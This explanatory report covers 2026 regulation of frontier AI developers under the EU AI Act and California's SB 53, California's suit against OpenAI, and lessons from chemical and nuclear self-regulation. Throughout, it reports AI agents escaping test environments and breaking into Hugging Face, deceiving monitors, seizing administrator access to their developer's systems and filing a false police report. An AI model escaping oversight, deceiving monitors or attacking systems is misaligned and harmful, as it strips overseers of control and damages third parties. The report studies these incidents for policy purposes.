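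The AI Office began by sending model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions on Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the supervisors as very cooperative until then and takes the requests as a sign that the preparation period was over.

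The summer's break-ins drew particular attention to OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. If incident reporting had worked as the code intends, the Commission should hardly have had to ask for the number of incidents. The companies may have believed that incidents in testing didn't count.

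Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Opening these cases would carry some political risk. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in the summer of 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The rules on general-purpose models remain in place so far. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, but this didn't directly affect its powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

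### Models still in testing

The AI Act may not cover the incidents the Commission is asking about. The text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider puts it on the market or into service. The Act's preamble extends this exemption to testing aimed at a future product. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models when the break-ins happened, so some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no case.

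People familiar with the Commission's plans took a different view, telling Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 offers some support for this view because it covers risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. That phrase would have very little effect if everything before launch were exempt. The code likewise calls for companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to isolate models so that they can't copy themselves to outside systems.

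However, companies can't give the Commission new powers by signing a code. The exemption is also the more specific rule about testing. It doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant its agents to stay isolated, so an accidental attack on Hugging Face would be hard to classify as a real-world test.

The Commission would have a stronger argument if the companies were already using the models for their own work. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider can put a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. Some purely internal uses are excepted, but not for models with systemic risk. On that reading, the exemption would end when a developer's staff started relying on a powerful model, even if no customer could use it yet. The exemption also wouldn't cover a model that was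 already on sale in the EU when the company tested it.

The Commission could also wait until the model is released. A company that puts a model on the European market must have good reasons to consider the model's risks acceptable, and it must take into account evidence such as a break-in during testing. Waiting would avoid most of the dispute, but it would not address a model that causes damage and is never put on the market.

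Timing is also a problem, because the attack on Hugging Face happened in July, days before the Commission gained the power to fine. OpenAI could object to being fined for earlier conduct. However, the duties themselves had applied for almost a year, and any failure to fix the problem afterwards would be easier to punish.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. If the lawyers are right, the EU has its strongest powers over models that are ready for customers and very few over those still in the laboratory, where the damage of July 2026 began.

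### Effects on releases

The code has certainly produced documents, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026.

It is much harder to show that the code changed a release. No developer has publicly attributed a delayed launch, or a feature missing in Europe, to the safety chapter. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 is better explained by the company's own framework and the attack on Hugging Face than by the Commission's powers, which began that month.

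Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Claude Mythos Preview before the Commission could compel developers to do so. Anthropic may have wanted good relations with its future regulator, or it may equally have wanted Europeans to fix their software before models with such hacking skills became common.

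Some of the code's effects may be visible only to the AI Office, through confidential reports. A company might have tested a model for four weeks where it would once have tested for one, or strengthened a filter after an outside evaluator got past it. If the aim is to stop a ratchet toward looser norms, this confidentiality is a weakness, because rivals wouldn't learn of the extra care and would have to rely on the AI Office to catch anyone who tested less.

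## California's SB 53 and its first tests

Under the EU code, companies send their safety frameworks and risk reports to a regulator, and the public sees little of either. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish such documents. Each company writes its own framework, and the state's attorney general can sue the company for not following it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into public accountability.

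### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had first proposed a tougher bill, SB 1047. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, that bill was aimed at models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee their development. It would also have required developers to hire outside auditors. Pho (2026) recalls in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the debate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

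Newsom agreed in his veto message that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. The governor's California Report on Frontier AI Policy later outlined a different approach, "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 follows this approach and is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later laws.

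Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after amendments had weakened it. According to a later California Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and allowed companies not to publish risk assessments of models they use in-house. They also limited some types of reportable incident to those that had caused harm, a change that mattered within a year. Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI opposed it.

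### Which companies the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets two thresholds. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, which is the same level at which Biden's reporting duty began. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small AI laboratory inside a rich company can count as a large developer.

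| | Frontier developer below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Must publish it and follow it |
| Report on each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Serious incidents | Must report them | Must report them |
| False statements | None about catastrophic risk | Also none about following its framework |
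| Whistleblowers | No retaliation | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Fine of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The missing fine in the middle column is a weakness. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it earns $500 million a year, and the Act sets no fine if it then fails to report an incident. Newcomers with little reputation to lose are among the companies most likely to lag behind. But a company above both thresholds can't opt out of the Act, whereas xAI could stay out of the 2023 White House pledge and Meta could refuse to sign the EU code.

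The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. An AI model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

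SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangerous information only if people can already find it in "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk because a rival's chatbot gives the same help, which is roughly the comparison that adjustment clauses allow. The company's own framework can still contain an adjustment clause, because the Act doesn't prescribe safeguards.

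### Enforcing a company's own promises

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its security for unreleased weights. It must also cover the risks of using a model in-house, such as the model getting around the company's oversight.

A company must publish its report on a new frontier model by the day of release. A large developer that published late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be in breach immediately, unless it could show that the release was mainly for evaluation, which the Act doesn't count as deployment. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their in-house risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

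The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer doesn't comply with its own framework. This is the main advance over the Seoul commitments, which a company could break without penalty. A promise to test for 20 days or to bring in two outside evaluators becomes a legal duty once the company puts it in its framework.

SB 53's maximum fine, $1 million, is small. If a company has a 50% chance of getting caught, that fine deters only shortcuts worth less than $500,000. The smallest company the law counts as a large developer takes in that much in about nine hours. For the same company, the EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be 15 times as large. SB 53 must therefore rely mostly on the embarrassment of a public lawsuit and on companies' fear that a proven violation would help other people sue them.

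The state also seems unlikely to catch many violations. Ziosi writes that the approach lets public bodies verify what companies claim, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to do so, which leaves the attorney general dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. The law's text supports the objection, since it requires no audits and creates no inspectors. A company must say in its report how far it involved outside evaluators, but it can answer "not at all".

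Whistleblowers are thus central to enforcement. A developer may not punish a protected employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

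But the whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer who builds test environments and notices agents escaping from them might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but may not protect them for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

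### Vague promises and changed ones

The same mechanism can penalize a company for making a specific commitment. Suppose one developer promises 20 days of testing and another promises "appropriate" testing. If the first tests for 15 days, it has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, while the second can test for three days and argue that this was appropriate. The first developer's lawyers will presumably advise it to use the vaguer wording next time.

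The attorney general could argue that a framework too vague to follow isn't a "compliant document", and that failing to publish a compliant one is also a violation. But the Act requires a company only to describe how it "approaches" each subject, which it can do without committing to a number. Ziosi lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make, and that choice will largely determine whether the law discourages precise promises.

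A company can also change its framework without anyone's approval, and nothing prevents the new version from being weaker. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. On a literal reading, a company could relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule the next day and publish its justification almost a month later. It would still have to summarise, on the day of release, what it had done to fulfil its framework, and it could not mislead the public about this.

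Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, and the law couldn't have stopped it. Anthropic has separate compliance documents, so the policy it weakened may not have been the one the state can enforce.

The duty to publish changes does make a ratchet easier to see. Customers, journalists and legislators can compare two versions of a framework and read the company's reasons for the difference. Rivals can read those reasons too, and may conclude that they can now relax their own frameworks and justify it the same way.

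### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with the release. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the dispute could become the law's first test.

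The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model at this level, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were needed only if strong hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. But it said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

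The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI couldn't be sure that the new one fell short. Nathan Calvin is general counsel at Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53 and so has an interest in seeing it enforced. He read the documents and thought the requirement didn't look ambiguous.

If the framework required the safeguards for every model at the High level, the autonomy tests are irrelevant and OpenAI broke its framework. Sincerely misreading the framework would not be a complete defence, because the Act's good-faith exception covers a company's statements, not its compliance with its framework. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the dispute is about whether its indirect tests were good enough. The Act sets no standard for such tests, so OpenAI would probably win.

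The way OpenAI resolved the ambiguity is a problem whichever reading is correct. If a company can say, when it releases a model, that an unclear rule doesn't apply, it has little need for the procedure for changing the rule. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording beforehand. Requiring this would be sensible because a company that has finished a model and wants to sell it is badly placed to interpret its own restrictions.

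The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The state did sue OpenAI nine months later, but over the July break-ins. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt any plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

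### Why nobody had to report the break-ins

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Pho reports that the state found the July attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold, and the Act's four types of incident explain why.

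| Critical safety incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gets into a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Arguable |

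KQED also attributes the gap to an exclusion for safety evaluations like OpenAI's, but the exclusion covers only incidents in which a model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so if they deceived its monitors along the way, the exclusion might not apply. Someone would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. For loss of control, the simpler explanation for the gap is that nobody was hurt.

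A press release from California Senator Wiener's office had listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents that companies would have to report. The Hugging Face attack was arguably both. Under the final text, a company doesn't have to report that its model escaped and broke into another company if there was no physical injury and the damage wasn't catastrophic. The EU code, by contrast, requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

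SB 53 gave the state no right to hear about the most informative incident of the year, which is a serious failure for a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, as Anthropic and Meta did with theirs. KQED asked how often models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it, and nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer.

The separate duty to follow a framework has no injury threshold. If a company's framework promised properly isolated test environments and the company didn't provide them, the attorney general could in principle seek a penalty even though the resulting attack wasn't reportable. That again depends on how specific the company made its framework.

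Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. Its auditors would have checked whether companies followed their safety protocols and might have noticed the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring that outside researchers found. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

### OpenAI's proposed amendments

On 21 August OpenAI called for such an update, becoming the first major AI developer to propose changes to the law. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as wanting SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes two main proposals.

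The first would extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defines as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The second would strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

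These changes would improve the law. The word "could" removes the need to wait for an injury, and the attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify. A duty on every large developer would also suit OpenAI, which had to tighten its own monitoring after July and would rather not be the only company paying for it. That is a self-interested reason to support the amendment, but a common minimum standard is supposed to spread such costs across competitors.

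The definition is still narrow. The attorney general later alleged that OpenAI's agents had also attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. No third party's security was involved, so the alleged attack wouldn't count as a serious incident under the first proposal, even though agents that control their developer's systems might be able to switch off its monitoring.

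California doesn't appear to have adopted the proposals. In November, Ziosi still listed ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents as one of the things California needs to do. The Act's built-in review requires the Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but it doesn't cover the definition of an incident.

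### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

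The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. However, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 prohibits. A breach of SB 53 could also support a claim under the unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones.

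Bonta has yet to prove his allegations, which include the following:

- OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with models, while assuring the public that it keeps these experiments under strict control.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
- The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it days later, from Hugging Face.
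- OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

The figure of 80, if accurate, is more than four times the 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by mid-October, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of event. With a lower reporting threshold, the state would have received the larger figure without a subpoena.

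A public nuisance is roughly a condition that endangers the community as a whole, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Either order could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine. A court order could also cover the company's conduct before release, which the EU may find hard to do.

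Bonta's approach is less certain than a specific statute, however. He will have to persuade a court that a test gone wrong endangers the public and not only the company that the agents attacked. His deception claim may be easier to prove, since a court can compare OpenAI's public statements about its test environments with what it knew. But a company could avoid such claims in future by making fewer assurances, much as SB 53 rewards a vague framework.

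OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state appeared to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, and to its stronger safeguards. The complaint has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. If a court order binds only OpenAI, rivals can keep testing as before while OpenAI pays for better containment. But they would probably read the judgment carefully, because the next case could be against them.

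A private lawsuit, also from November, avoids this problem by naming the companies. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege, among other things, that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Only the attorney general can recover SB 53's penalties, but private groups can seek a court order under the unfair competition law.

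### New York and federal pre-emption

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with SB 53 and with bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks. While SB 53 and the RAISE Act were pending in 2025, they differed on hacking. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California had narrowed its reporting duty to incidents that caused physical harm, while New York's bill also covered potential harm. Wording like New York's might well have covered the July attack.

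Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Ziosi credits the law with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois. Similar laws in several states make it harder for a company to escape the duties by moving. Other states could also repeat California's mistakes if their legislators copy its definition of an incident.

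Congress could override all of these laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. The Office of Emergency Services may also let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter.

CSIS describes the federal government as actively opposed to state regulation of frontier AI. But the Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws stalled in September 2026, and the three stronger bills before Congress in December would leave stricter state laws in place. Americans for Responsible Innovation worries that Congress might instead adopt SB 53 as the national standard. The group quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, no state could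 raise the $1 million fine or require companies to report a break-in that injured nobody.

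## Industries that policed themselves: chemicals and nuclear power

In September 2026, President Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Two older industries had already tried this. American chemical companies set up Responsible Care after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. As far as researchers can tell, Responsible Care didn't make its members cut pollution faster than other firms, but INPO probably made reactors safer.

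### The rules of Responsible Care

The 1984 Bhopal gas leak damaged the reputations of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm couldn't repair its reputation alone. In October 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, ratified Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme that every member firm had to adopt.

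The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes prescribed actions without setting performance targets. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the rules, but it never did. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association took this approach partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

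The association's members were supposed to tell the public about their safety and environmental policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that a campaign group phoned 192 of their plants in 1992 with nine questions. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced peer review in 1996. When the campaigners tried again in 1998, only a quarter of plants could or would provide the required information.

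### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using federal emissions data from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. There were 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants.

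The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members don't appear to have led the reduction. After 1990, the annual rate of reduction rose from its late-1980s level by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants. The gap was about a ninth of a standard deviation a year, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

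In a second test, King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, so the result depended on firms that joined or left the programme. The gap was no longer statistically significant. Together, the two tests are good evidence that members didn't improve faster, but weaker evidence that the programme slowed them down.

Firms chose whether to join, and if those with the hardest pollution problems signed up, they might have improved slowly under any programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using the characteristics of a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, and its Louisiana plant would then join too. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change there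 is more plausibly due to membership. This assumes that Dow doesn't use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up its Louisiana plant.

The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, equivalent to nearly four years of reductions at the average plant's rate of 4% a year. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution relative to plant size, found increases of 7–9%, and only in some of its calculations. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that members reduced pollution on average.

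The results for accidents, by contrast, favour the programme. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants, so the size of the estimated effect depends heavily on the method.

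The contrast makes sense if companies used Responsible Care to learn things they already wanted to know. An explosion kills a company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, so advice on preventing one is worth following even if nobody checks. Neighbours bear much more of the harm from pollution, and a company can save money by ignoring advice on reducing it.

### Joining for the reputation

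A free rider in a scheme like this ignores the rules but benefits from the good name that other members create. Suppose membership brings a company goodwill worth 5, and following the rules costs 3. A member that complies gains 2, while one that ignores the rules gains 5 for as long as it remains a member. If an expelled company loses all of that goodwill, a member does better by complying only when the chance of being expelled for ignoring the rules is above 60%, and in Responsible Care that chance was effectively zero.

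Membership can also hide differences between firms, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". If every company has the same certificate, customers and campaigners find it harder to identify the poor performers. After an accident, a company can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. A scheme can therefore protect a poor performer from the outside pressure that might have made it improve.

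The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same branch of the industry. They were also larger and better known, so they had more reputation to protect. The tendency of dirtier firms to join fits the free-rider explanation but doesn't prove it, because those firms also had the most to learn from other members. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms later rushed to join the programme or that clean ones left because of them.

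### Certification from 2005

The association eventually accepted that it needed outside checks. From 2005 it required every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor, first by the end of 2007 and then every three years. This should have made free riding harder.

In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents either. However, accidents serious enough to enter the federal records are rare. The larger sample in their 2014 draft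 contained only 150 in 16 years, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

The emissions result is most likely due to what the auditors checked. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, they certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not that its emissions were below any particular level. A company with modest goals could pass if its paperwork was in order. By 2002, the law also covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so certification had less to add.

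Auditing has had better results elsewhere. The same draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which the association modelled its certification, and both found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. But auditors can only hold a company to the standard they are given, which is a problem for the outside auditors in the 2026 AI accord, because each company sets its own standards.

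The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24% fall in the most serious class of process safety events since 2017. These figures may reflect real progress, but without the same figures for non-members they can't show that the programme caused it.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

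The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", but also wanted strict government regulation. The industry founded INPO two months later, in December 1979. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) described what followed, based on more than a hundred interviews, and considered it a surprising success for self-regulation.

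*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, gives the fullest description of INPO's inspections. The commission was looking for a model for the oil industry. At that time INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from the industry, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing its findings.

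INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Each year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and read out every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1 and most of the others a 2. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain it to the others during the meeting. A 5 meant serious operational problems and led to a shutdown, but INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s.

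The grades also affected insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures plant owners against damage and interruptions at their own sites, could inspect the grades and charged top-rated plants less. It required owners to belong to INPO or demonstrate equivalent oversight. No owner had ever tried to leave INPO, and one that did would probably have lost its coverage.

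INPO didn't publish its grades, but it met four times a year with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and told it about serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox note that Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Utilities could usually settle matters among themselves, but they knew the NRC might intervene if they didn't.

### Peach Bottom

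On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down two reactors at its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Zack Pate, INPO's president, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. According to the group's chronology, operators had been sleeping on the job, playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls.

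INPO had known for more than two years that the plant had pervasive safety problems. Its inspectors started reporting them in December 1984, and when the company's answers were unsatisfactory, INPO responded with more visits, meetings and letters. According to Three Mile Island Alert, one INPO review found 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving staff performance. Pate warned the company's chief that nothing would improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change.

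Private pressure from other utilities had failed for 27 months. Even after the shutdown, an INPO visit in October found little sign that senior managers were being held to account. When Philadelphia Electric then submitted a plan to restart the reactors, INPO's panel of industry experts condemned it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

INPO could not keep the reactors closed, but the NRC could, so Philadelphia Electric could no longer ignore criticism and carry on generating power. Unlike the NRC, INPO had people who had run similar plants and could tell whether the recovery plan would work. Other utilities learned from the case that a bad report from INPO could end a chief executive's career.

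### How good is the evidence for INPO?

According to the oil spill commission, the nuclear industry had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns by 2011, and one measure of radiation safety had improved sixfold since the 1980s. But every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for chemicals. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is a common difficulty in concentrated industries. The improvement could also be partly due to better equipment or to regulation after Three Mile Island.

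Critics doubted that the regulator was much of a threat. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC chief who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". But the NRC closed Peach Bottom that same year, so it had not left regulation entirely to the industry. It could still miss serious problems. A 2011 StoneTurn report on nuclear oversight pointed out that the NRC rated the Davis-Besse plant among the top performers just before a major safety failure there.

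INPO and Responsible Care have both lasted, so survival doesn't show that a programme works, but INPO has also kept its inspections and its connection to the regulator. In November 2025 the NRC's chair appeared at INPO's annual conference for chief executives, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

### What AI developers have and lack

King and Lenox thought INPO worked better than Responsible Care because it had fewer members, less competition between them and a regulator that could punish free riders. AI developers have some of these advantages.

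| | Responsible Care | INPO | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared exposure to one firm's accident | Strong after Bhopal, weak for everyday pollution | Strong, since one meltdown could threaten the whole industry | Partial |
| Members | 130 to 160 firms out of about 1,500 | All 26 nuclear utilities in 2011 | Six in the 2026 accord, with rivals outside it |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, then audits of management systems | Peer teams at every site every two years | Auditors that each company hires |
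| Power to stop a laggard | Expulsion, never used | NRC could close a plant | EU can restrict a model; US bills are pending |

A serious AI disaster would probably bring stricter rules for every developer, so the companies have a common interest in preventing one. But a company may benefit from a rival's smaller failures, because a customer who loses confidence in one chatbot can switch to another the same day. Electricity companies had less to gain from each other's troubles because regulation limited competition between them, so they gave up little by lending good engineers to a struggling plant.

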